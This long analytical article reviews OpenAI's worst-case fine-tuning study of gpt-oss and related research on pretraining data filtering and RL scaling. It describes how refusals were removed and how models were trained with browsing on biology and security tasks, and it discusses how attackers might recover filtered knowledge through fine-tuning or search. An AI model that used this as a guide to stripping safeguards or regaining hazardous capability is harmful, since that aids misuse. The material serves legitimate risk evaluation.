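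The researchers first made a version of gpt-oss that refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. They could then compare later versions with this one.

For biology, the model learned to mix reasoning with web searches in a single rollout. The original gpt-oss could already use a browser, but OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological-risk tests, so improving that skill seemed worthwhile. The training tasks combined browsing exercises with public and in-house biology questions.

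For cybersecurity, the model used a terminal to run commands on an isolated practice computer with common security-testing tools. It had web access here too. In both fields, OpenAI trained and tested the model at its highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they judged gpt-oss to be far below the threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to bring the model up to it.

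OpenAI does not report how many GPU-hours either training run took. It assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but may have spent more or less than that itself.

### The models used for comparison

The experiment mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. Benchmarks cannot measure this directly, so much of the argument depends on the comparison with o3. If the retrained gpt-oss scores below o3, it is probably below High too.

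For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. For the cybersecurity tests, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. This comparison helps assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools and models. If an attacker can already download a model that is equally good at a dangerous task, releasing gpt-oss adds little risk.

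The comparison favours gpt-oss, so any lead the retrained gpt-oss has over the three other open models is probably too large. OpenAI did not retrain those models or give them a browser, and used only prompts and repeated sampling to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get out of them. To partly fill the gap, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on R1, to estimate roughly how R1 performs with a browser.

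### Four biology tests and their expert baselines

OpenAI can't test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it tests skills that such a project would need. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, and the original model refused many questions in only one of the four in-house tests.

**Protocol debugging.** A protocol is a written, step-by-step procedure for laboratory work. ProtocolQA questions are based on published protocols with an error introduced. Each question describes the failed result, and the test-taker must work out how to fix the protocol. OpenAI turned 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which another model graded. The human scores come from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, who answered the questions themselves.

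The expert baseline is 54%, but OpenAI's two documents describe it differently. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it a consensus score and gives the median expert's score as 42%. The retrained gpt-oss scored below both figures, even though OpenAI had added training data for this skill.

OpenAI developed a long-answer biology test with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions cover the whole process of creating a biological threat, and a model grades the answers against a detailed rubric. The original gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored far above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

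That result is less alarming than it looks, because the three other open-weight models also did far better than the experts, and the retrained gpt-oss scored within noise of all three. Answers score higher on a rubric when they cover many points at length, which language models do well and busy experts may not. OpenAI did check how well the grading model agreed with a trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusted the rubric in response.

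The **tacit knowledge** test, also made with Gryphon Scientific, has multiple-choice questions about things that people outside a field would struggle to find out, or that only someone who had tried the relevant procedure would know. The questions are unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

Every model beat OpenAI's baseline of 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached its consensus baseline of 80%. The consensus baseline uses the experts' most common answer to each question. It is higher because experts who make different mistakes tend to outvote one another's errors.

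OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers asked for a debugging test that training data could not have contaminated. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, so a model may have been trained on the correct versions. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists instead wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps substantially. The scientists then described realistic mistakes and their consequences.

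OpenAI kept 52 protocols, each with three questions, from more than 100 submissions. Twelve experts with PhDs answered one question per protocol, and Wallace and colleagues tested the models on the same 52 questions. The 80th-percentile expert scored only 36.4%, and every model scored lower, with o3 the closest.

Gpt-oss did best on questions answerable from text and worst on finding out why an experiment failed. It also can't read images, and OpenAI notes that this limits its use for laboratory work that depends on seeing what happened.

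### Refusals, browsing and skill

Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater capability. Their charts show the stages separately, and an unofficial summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes lists what appear to be the charts' values. Most of these values agree with the paper's text, but the summary puts o3 about a point ahead of the retrained model on tacit knowledge, while the paper puts the retrained model a point ahead. The model card, like the summary, ranks o3 first. The figures below are therefore approximate, and differences of a point or two mean little.

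| Test (scores in %) | Original | No refusals | Plus browsing | Plus biology data | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form answers | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

On long-form answers, 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained, or 87%, came from the model no longer refusing. Browsing and biology data added between four and five points each. The model already had most of this knowledge about biological threats before RL, so comparing only the first and last scores would overstate how much RL taught it.

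The results for tacit knowledge were different. The original model rarely refused these questions, so ending refusals made almost no difference. Browsing added 8.4 points and the biology data only 0.3, probably because the questions are about obscure facts and a model that searches well can look some of them up.

The score on ProtocolQA dropped by four points when the model stopped refusing. It then rose by 3.1 points with browsing and another 2.6 with biology data, for a net gain of 1.7 points over the original, or about two more right answers out of 108. Measured from the version without refusals, the gain is 5.7 points, or about six questions. Both gains are smaller than the margin of error for a score near 28% on 108 questions, which is roughly eight points either way if the model answers each question once.

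On TroubleshootingBench, the whole process added 2.7 points, which is between one and two questions out of 52.

The biology data raised scores by between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test, and this gain is the closest measure of added skill in biology. The gain from browsing is harder to classify. Searching well is a skill that helps an attacker whether or not the model has learned any biology, but the figures do not separate the effect of having a browser from the effect of being trained to use one. If most of the gain comes from the browser itself, an attacker could get it without any RL.

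### Results against other models in biology

On the in-house tests, the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the rest. The gap was widest on ProtocolQA, at about 11 points in the Paper Notes figures.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though mostly by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues describe it as comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss beat the other three models by a statistically significant margin. In the Paper Notes figures, the retrained version leads R1-0528 on that benchmark by 7.3 points, or about four questions.

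It is fairer to compare the original gpt-oss with other open models when none of them has a browser. On most of the tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without substantially advancing the frontier.

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from new biotechnologies. SecureBio's four tests cover:

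- the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts;
- common methods in molecular biology, in 200 questions;
- problems in virology experiments, in 101 questions that need no images;
- rare expertise that few biologists have, in 70 open questions graded with rubrics.

Wallace and colleagues found that, on average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

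If the Paper Notes figures are right, the reported lead of 3 to 5 points holds on three of the four tests. The fully trained model is ahead of Perplexity's R1-based product by 3.0 points on pathogens, 4.5 on molecular biology and 4.8 on rare expertise, but 8.4 points behind on virology. Averaged over all four tests, its lead would be only about one point. The published averages may leave virology out, since the summary has no virology score for o3.

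The same figures show little evidence that the extra biology data helped on SecureBio's tests. The version with this data scored between 0.3 points higher and 1.8 points lower than the version with browsing alone. The small gains on OpenAI's own tests may therefore be specific to the kinds of question in those tests.

SecureBio's wider assessment also included longer tasks and manual probing by experts. According to OpenAI's summary, the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth. A model can match another on short questions and still be a worse assistant over a long project, so the two findings are compatible.

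### How OpenAI trained and tested the security version

Wallace and colleagues took capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions and sorted them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional sets, leaving a further set uncategorised. They trained the model on 264 challenges drawn from all the sets except the professional one. The challenges included codebreaking, flaws in websites and programs, and the analysis of digital evidence.

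The researchers kept the professional challenges for the final test. They removed the few challenges in Cybench, an existing security benchmark, that overlapped with their other sets, and used the rest to decide when to stop training. Choosing the stopping point with the test set itself could have inflated the final score, because some of the apparent improvement would have been luck.

People often publish their solutions to competition challenges, so a model with web access could look them up. The researchers had o3 search several times for every website that hosted a solution or a challenge's source code, and they blocked the sites it found. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden string or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were common security terms. They saw no case of the model using its browser to cheat.

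Blocking was the right choice, because a real target does not come with a published solution. But it can't remove solutions that were in the model's original training data. The challenges are public, and some may have been online before June 2024, gpt-oss's knowledge cutoff. Memorised solutions would tend to raise scores both before and after retraining, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the gain.

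OpenAI's scoring method also affects what the test can detect. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. By the formula given earlier, a challenge that the model solves once in 16 attempts gets a pass@12 of 0.75, and one that it solves twice gets 0.95. If training raised the number of successes on one challenge from 1 to 12, the model would be twelve times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its pass@12 would rise only from 0.75 to 1.

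Pass@12 is appropriate for assessing an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it measures reliability poorly, and RL improves reliability most directly. Even with small gains in pass@12, the retrained model could have solved the same challenges more consistently.

### Security results

On the professional challenges, training appeared to improve the score slightly, but the result was within the original model's confidence intervals. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. OpenAI did not report the retrained model's scores on the high school and collegiate challenges because it had trained the model on them.

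Wallace and colleagues label their intervals as 95%, but the method they describe, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, gives 90% intervals. True 95% intervals would be wider. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts at each challenge, so they reflect chance variation between attempts but not how much the score might change with a different set of challenges. Both points make it harder to claim a real gain.

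The harder test used five *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to explore a network and combine several steps to reach a goal, whereas in a capture-the-flag challenge it usually attacks one program or machine. A cyber range is therefore closer to a real intrusion, though still simpler than a company's systems. OpenAI rated four of the ranges as easy and one as medium.

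No model completed any of the five tasks without hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional to solve all five, along with most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

The two documents differ on whether hints helped. In the study, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. In the model card, OpenAI reports that no model solved any range, even with hints that gave a rough plan for reaching the goal. The release version may have performed differently from the near-final copy, but in both documents the models were far from solving the ranges on their own.

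A score of zero both before and after training is weak evidence about whether training helped, because a model could get twice as far into a network and still score zero. Graded checks like those in *ExploitBench* would have shown any partial progress. OpenAI also ran only 30 trials, and 30 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10% per attempt. The small number of trials matters less here because several models failed on all five ranges.

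### Why security training added so little

According to Wallace and colleagues, the model improved more in biology than in cybersecurity because most of its gains in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing, neither of which helped much in cybersecurity.

The original gpt-oss never refused a security task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Many of the tasks look like ordinary security work, and capture-the-flag challenges are designed as exercises.

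Browsing did not help much either, even though OpenAI had trained the model to solve challenges with the browser available. According to a classifier model's review of the attempts, the retrained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time.

RL would be expected to produce this behaviour if browsing rarely leads to success, because attempts that include a search would then earn no more reward than attempts without one. The blocklist may have contributed, because it covered whole websites, and sites that host solutions to old challenges often also have general advice on security techniques. A real attacker would have access to that advice, so the 4% figure may underestimate how useful browsing can be.

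Wallace and colleagues report that the model failed mostly because of problems with *agentic* work, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Agentic work means long tasks in which a model has to plan, use tools and respond to results. The model misjudged how long its tools would run before they timed out, and wasted time on slow commands. Sometimes it gave up early and guessed, or dropped an approach that was working. It also made formatting errors when it used tools, and on the cyber ranges it used the hints too little.

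OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agentic tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that training on 264 security challenges did little to fix these weaknesses. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and extra scaffolding, but neither added more than four percentage points.

The explanation is plausible, and the facts about refusals support it well, but the part about agentic weaknesses is less certain. RL should discourage habits such as wasting time, because attempts that run out of time earn no reward. The habits may have survived because the training run was too short, because 264 challenges were too few, or because the model could not do any better at its size. Wallace and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these possibilities, but they acknowledge that the training set was fairly small and patchy, with many codebreaking tasks but no examples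 of previously unknown flaws in real software.

If the model had reached its limit, an attacker with more money would also have gained little. But if OpenAI had too few challenges, an attacker with a better set of them might have got further on the same budget.

OpenAI did not find a large improvement in cybersecurity, where reliable verifiers would have made such a gain strong evidence of new skill. Scores rose much more in biology, but they measured written answers, and the gains came mainly from sources other than new biological knowledge. Neither result is a clear case of RL giving a model a dangerous skill it did not already have.

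### Chemistry without a result

OpenAI's framework treats biological and chemical risks as one category, and the training data included chemistry. Wallace and colleagues used the chemistry part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions related to hazardous knowledge, and added in-house multiple-choice questions about chemical reactions, molecules and the naming of organic compounds.

OpenAI did not report a separate result for chemistry. Its four in-house tests and SecureBio's four are all about biology. OpenAI still concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High capability in "Biological and Chemical" risk, but for chemistry it inferred this from the biology results. METR also describes the experiments as covering the combined category.

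Some of the inference from biology to chemistry is reasonable. A model that no longer refuses biology questions will probably answer chemistry questions too, and a model that searches the web well can look up either subject. Skill is harder to infer, because the retrained gpt-oss was much better at answering questions than at working out why a biology experiment had failed, and these results don't show whether the same gap exists in chemistry.

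There is also no way to tell whether training on the chemistry questions had any effect. Even a higher score on similar questions would show only that the model had become better at multiple-choice chemistry. To estimate what an attacker could gain, an evaluator would need chemistry tasks kept out of training, scores on them from before and after RL, and a baseline from practising chemists.

### A comparison from mid-2025

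OpenAI's o3 was a strong model when the company ran the study, but it is no longer near the frontier. By November 2026, the web page for Wallace and colleagues' study linked to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's latest models.

Wallace and colleagues chose o3 as the comparison in biology because it lay below OpenAI's High threshold. Performing worse than o3 therefore meant that gpt-oss was probably below High, not that it was close to the best model available. When the paper was published, OpenAI already had a more capable system in biology, ChatGPT Agent, which can browse and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had released it in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

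In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that every model it had evaluated was meaningfully below High, but those models dated from the first half of 2025. Mythos Preview's 2026 results on *ExploitBench* show how much newer models have improved. Those tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores can't be compared directly, but it would be a mistake to cite the gpt-oss results as evidence of what current models can do.

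Gpt-oss has not changed, so the finding that it gained little from further RL with OpenAI's 2025 methods still holds. But the model's marginal risk has probably fallen, since attackers can now choose from newer open-weight models.

The cybersecurity result is the hardest to apply to those newer models. If Wallace and colleagues are right that poor planning and tool use held gpt-oss back, a model better at long tasks would succeed more often during training, giving RL more successes to reinforce. Training on the same 264 challenges might then produce a much larger gain. They warned that if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High capability.

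## What in-domain data contributes

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology questions and security challenges, but the data itself added only a few points to its scores. This may be because the data lacked something the model needed. Training data can supply facts, practice at a kind of task, or a signal of which answers are correct, and few datasets supply all three.

In a harmless example from baking, a recipe tells the cook to mix yeast into water at 70°C, the loaf does not rise, and the model has to explain why. It needs to know that water this hot kills yeast. It also has to work back from the flat loaf to the step that caused it, which gets easier with practice. Whoever trains the model needs the correct answer to score its attempts.

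An RL task gives the model practice and a reward signal, but usually not the facts it needs, because the model sees only the score for its own attempt and never the reference answer. If the model knows that hot water kills yeast but seldom considers this when asked why a loaf failed, RL can make that line of reasoning more frequent. If it doesn't know this, almost every attempt will fail and earn no reward. Multiple-choice questions are a partial exception because the model can guess. But a correct guess among four options conveys at most two bits of information, and the model may learn only that this answer goes with this question.

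Text is better than RL at supplying facts. In pre-training, the model predicts every token of a document and the training algorithm corrects each prediction, so an article of 2,000 tokens provides about 2,000 corrections. But an article on yeast doesn't give the model practice at diagnosing anything. Rathi and Radford (2026) go as far as to argue, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that pre-training gives a model its capabilities and later training only brings them out in a usable form. RL can also teach a model to look up facts with a browser, but then the model depends on finding the right page each time.

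### The gpt-oss training data

OpenAI's biology mix included data from public benchmarks and in-house question sets. One of those sets was made with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also helped write two of the tests. OpenAI reused the browsing tasks on which it had trained Deep Research, its web-research tool, and generated a synthetic set of error-finding tasks. The mix also included the data that taught the model not to refuse.

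OpenAI used all of this for RL and did no further pre-training on biology text, so the model could get new facts mainly through the browser. That fits the scores on the tacit knowledge test, where browsing helped and the biology data made almost no difference.

Wallace and colleagues say their data is relatively small and does not cover every skill, because experts have to select and check material for dangerous capabilities. They do not report the number of biology tasks, so it is hard to judge how much biology practice the model got.

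### A dataset aimed at the weakest skill

In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so Wallace and colleagues built a dataset for that skill. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. This method takes little effort and gives a fairly reliable signal, because planting an error is much easier than finding one and the answer is known in advance. So o3 could write useful tasks even though it also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, the debugging test.

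The synthetic dataset is the study's best test of whether targeted data can raise a weak skill, but the retrained model still scored far below the experts on ProtocolQA. All the biology data together added less than three points. Wallace and colleagues report no run without the synthetic data, so its separate contribution is unknown.

The tasks may have differed too much from the test. In training, the model looked for a planted error, whereas in ProtocolQA it is given a failed result and has to work out how to fix the procedure. The model can also earn the training reward without understanding the experiment, either by finding a detail that doesn't fit the rest of the page, such as a quantity, or by comparing the protocol with a memorized original.

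Another possibility is that the model lacked facts about how experiments go wrong, which people seldom write down. If so, more tasks of the same kind would have helped little. More tasks would have helped if the model had the facts and needed practice, but OpenAI did not test a larger set. The result is stronger evidence against this dataset than against targeted data in general.

### Less biology text, similar scores

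OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss could learn in pre-training. It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut the data from several biology-related datasets by about half.

To see whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks and was trained without that cut. They gave o4-mini the same training to reduce refusals and expected it to do better in biology, but it scored about the same. They concluded that limiting the data had brought no easy safety benefit, and suggested that attackers may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

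The first conclusion is reasonable for the halved datasets, because biology texts repeat one another a great deal. If OpenAI kept each document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in ten documents would remain in at least one of them 99.9% of the time, compared with half the time for a fact that appears in only one. If OpenAI instead kept every document but showed it to the model half as often, no fact would disappear. Ordinary biology scores should barely change in either case.

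The inference about attackers is weaker, because an attacker would look for the hazardous documents that the filters had removed, not add back a random half of ordinary biology. The comparison gives little evidence about the hazardous documents unless o4-mini had trained on them, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether it had. The filters were older than both models, so OpenAI may well have used them for o4-mini too. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect of the missing data.

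Wallace and colleagues leave open whether restoring the filtered documents would bring gains beyond those from RL. They list this as a limitation, noting that it might, and that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world. Testing this would mean training gpt-oss on the removed text, running the same RL again and comparing the result with that of RL alone. OpenAI was well placed to do so because it knew what its filters had removed, while an attacker would have to find similar material.

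### Filtering in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, the same month as the gpt-oss study, reports a more controlled experiment. It compares several language models trained from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, so differences in their biology scores should come mostly from the data.

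The stronger of the two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to review the flagged documents and removed only about 5%. The researchers then tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the public question set that OpenAI used for training. When the filtered models had to complete an answer instead of choosing a letter, they scored at about chance level. Their scores in other fields did not noticeably fall.

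O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents related to the removed topics. They made two passes through the documents, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. By comparison, a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pre-training.

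This appears to contradict OpenAI's result. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two results and suggest that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, which makes precise comparison hard. The results most likely differ because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their topics, erring on the side of removing too much, and compared the resulting model with one trained on all of it, while OpenAI compared two amounts of partly overlapping data.

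*Deep Ignorance* supports the idea that adding in-domain text back brings no quick gain, but for a different reason from OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw no sign that gpt-oss lacked much in-domain knowledge, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked so much that training on 305 million tokens did not restore it.

An easier way around the filter is to give the model the missing information directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An attacker who gives a filtered model a search tool may therefore not need to restore its knowledge, provided the information is online and the model can find it. This matters more for the OpenAI study than the fine-tuning result does, because gpt-oss can browse.

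### How durable filtering is

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run from the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. A million dollars would pay for 20,000 such runs. But the attack already used each document twice, so an attacker would need much more text to make good use of that budget. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues also describe the attack as having recovered the lost performance, which is not what O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance*.

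Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of written language. They removed virus proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. For models of up to 3 billion weights, this restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80. The cost rose with model size. It does not include finding the data, which is mostly public for proteins.

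The amount of text an attacker needs also depends on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the largest model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text without achieving full recovery. But prediction improves as soon as a model picks up the style and vocabulary of medical journals, so the result doesn't show that the model could answer medical questions as well as the unfiltered one. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model during pre-training to be bad at predicting some of the removed text, recovery took 20 times as many tokens, still only about 2 million.

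Filtering seems to matter more as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, filtering whole documents hurt medical text prediction as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, and filtering individual tokens hurt it as much as a cut by a factor of more than 7,000. If the trend continues up to the size of gpt-oss, thorough filtering should leave a visible gap, which is another reason to doubt that OpenAI's comparison tested thorough filtering.

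O'Brien (2026) has since written on the forum LessWrong that he worries *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information in the prompt. In 2025, he thought a model added little for a person who already had a search tool. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up his own work, even though he already knew how to code.

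There is less evidence on filtering in security. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed both text and RL tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and they don't separate the effect of removing the text from that of removing the tasks. They also describe the model before anyone has fine-tuned it, so they don't show how much of the 9.5-point gap an attacker could close by fine-tuning.

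### Skill or familiarity with the test

A model that trains on tasks resembling a test may get better at the underlying skill, or may only learn how to do well on the test, such as which answer length scores best. O'Brien and colleagues saw a possible case of this when they altered the internal activity of their filtered models to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. Scores on other questions rose in the multiple-choice format but not when the models had to complete the answer. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

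OpenAI's training data and tests came partly from the same sources. One of the public training sets belongs to the same benchmark collection as the ProtocolQA test, and Gryphon Scientific contributed to both the training data and the tests. The biology data helped most on the long-answer test made with Gryphon, and it did not clearly help on SecureBio's tests. Familiarity with similar material would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the differences are small.

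An evaluator could check whether the improvement comes from familiarity with the question format by training a second copy of the model on questions in the same format from a harmless field, such as baking. If the second copy gained as much on the biology test, the improvement would be mostly due to that familiarity. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar control for text and found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change their filtered models' biology scores.

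### What expert data costs

O'Brien and colleagues expect high-quality data to become a greater obstacle for attackers than computation. They cite WMDP, whose datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000, or 4,000 times the estimated cost of one fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the WMDP figure also includes chemistry and security material and the test itself. For fine-tuning data alone, O'Brien and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of dollars plus a lot of expert time. They add that genuinely hazardous data could be much harder to produce than WMDP, which is fairly harmless.

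An attacker can get some of the data for free. WMDP and the other benchmarks in OpenAI's mix are public. An attacker can also collect scientific papers, and can use an open-weight model to plant errors in protocols, as OpenAI did with o3. These sources are weakest on practical knowledge that people rarely publish, which is also where gpt-oss was weakest. Someone with laboratory experience has to write the tasks that cover this knowledge, along with their answers. At an assumed $100 per task, 5,000 tasks would cost $500,000, or half of a million-dollar budget, before any training. The attacker would also have to find experts willing to do the work, and might have to explain what it was for.

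In security, challenges from public competitions give an attacker free training tasks and a free reward signal. Tasks based on real software take more work, but anyone can build them from flaws that developers have already patched, as Lee and Brumley did for *ExploitBench*. The cost of expert data is therefore likely to limit an attacker less in security than in biology.

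## What more training compute buys

An attacker with a set of training tasks must still decide how long to train on them. Scores usually climb quickly at first and then more slowly, so an evaluator who trains a model on one budget has to estimate what a larger budget would add. It also matters whether a higher score means the model can do something new or only succeeds more often at things it could already do.

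### A learning curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to a large set of RL runs, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than the H100. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps the model made 16 attempts at each of them. They found that the average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

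R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 0.45 after 10,000 hours, 0.57 after 100,000 and 0.60 after 1,000,000. The first tenfold increase adds about 12 points, and the second adds fewer than three. B was about 1.7 in the largest run by Khatri and colleagues. With that value, this model would be within a point of its ceiling by 100,000 hours.

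That run trained the 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted a curve to the first half, which predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half followed the curve closely, and the score levelled off near 0.65. They also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, for 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted most of that run from its first 16,000. Runs of this size are realistic for a well-funded attacker. Khatri and colleagues also put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, though on a different chip, and OpenAI's simulated attacker could afford a run of about that size.

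A short run is much less informative. The hypothetical model above scores 0.40 after 5,000 hours, 0.45 after 10,000 and 0.50 after 20,000, gaining five points with each doubling. An evaluator who stopped there could just as well assume that every further doubling adds five points and predict 0.78 at a million hours instead of 0.60.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for programming and planning. Neither run had specifically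 trained the model to plan, so the planning forecasts partly tested whether forecasts carry over to new fields.

Without GPU-hours for the retrained versions of gpt-oss, outsiders can't place them on a curve of either kind.

### Why the ceiling belongs to one recipe

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. The training method must also stay fixed, because changing it can change the ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer alone raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates, also raised it by a large margin. By comparison, the ceiling varied by no more than about 0.015 either way across three runs of the same recipe.

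Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, but both slowed early progress. A method that looks worse on a small budget can therefore do better on a large one, so an evaluator who picks a method after a few low-compute trials may pick the wrong one. Other choices, such as how the software scales the advantages, had little effect on the ceiling.

Performance depends heavily on which model is trained. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. An attacker who can choose between open-weight models may gain more by starting with a better one than by training longer.

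Some recipes also break down before they reach any ceiling. The simple method that Khatri and colleagues started with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, because the model's answers grew so long that the software had to cut off more than a tenth of them. If the score stops rising during an evaluator's training run, the limit may therefore be the recipe rather than the model. An attacker with a better recipe could then reach a higher score with the same weights and tasks.

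The ceiling also depends on the test. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-back problems from the same collection as the training data. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems were still rising. A smooth curve on beginner-level security challenges would therefore be weak evidence about performance on professional-level ones.

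### How far RL can lift a rare success

A simple calculation shows how the starting model can limit what RL achieves. For RL with a drift penalty, Li and Liu write the goal as

maximise: average of R(y) − β × average of log(q(y) / p0(y))

The model gives answer y with probability p0(y) before training and q(y) after it, and R(y) is the reward for that answer. Both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second average, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets how heavily that drift counts.

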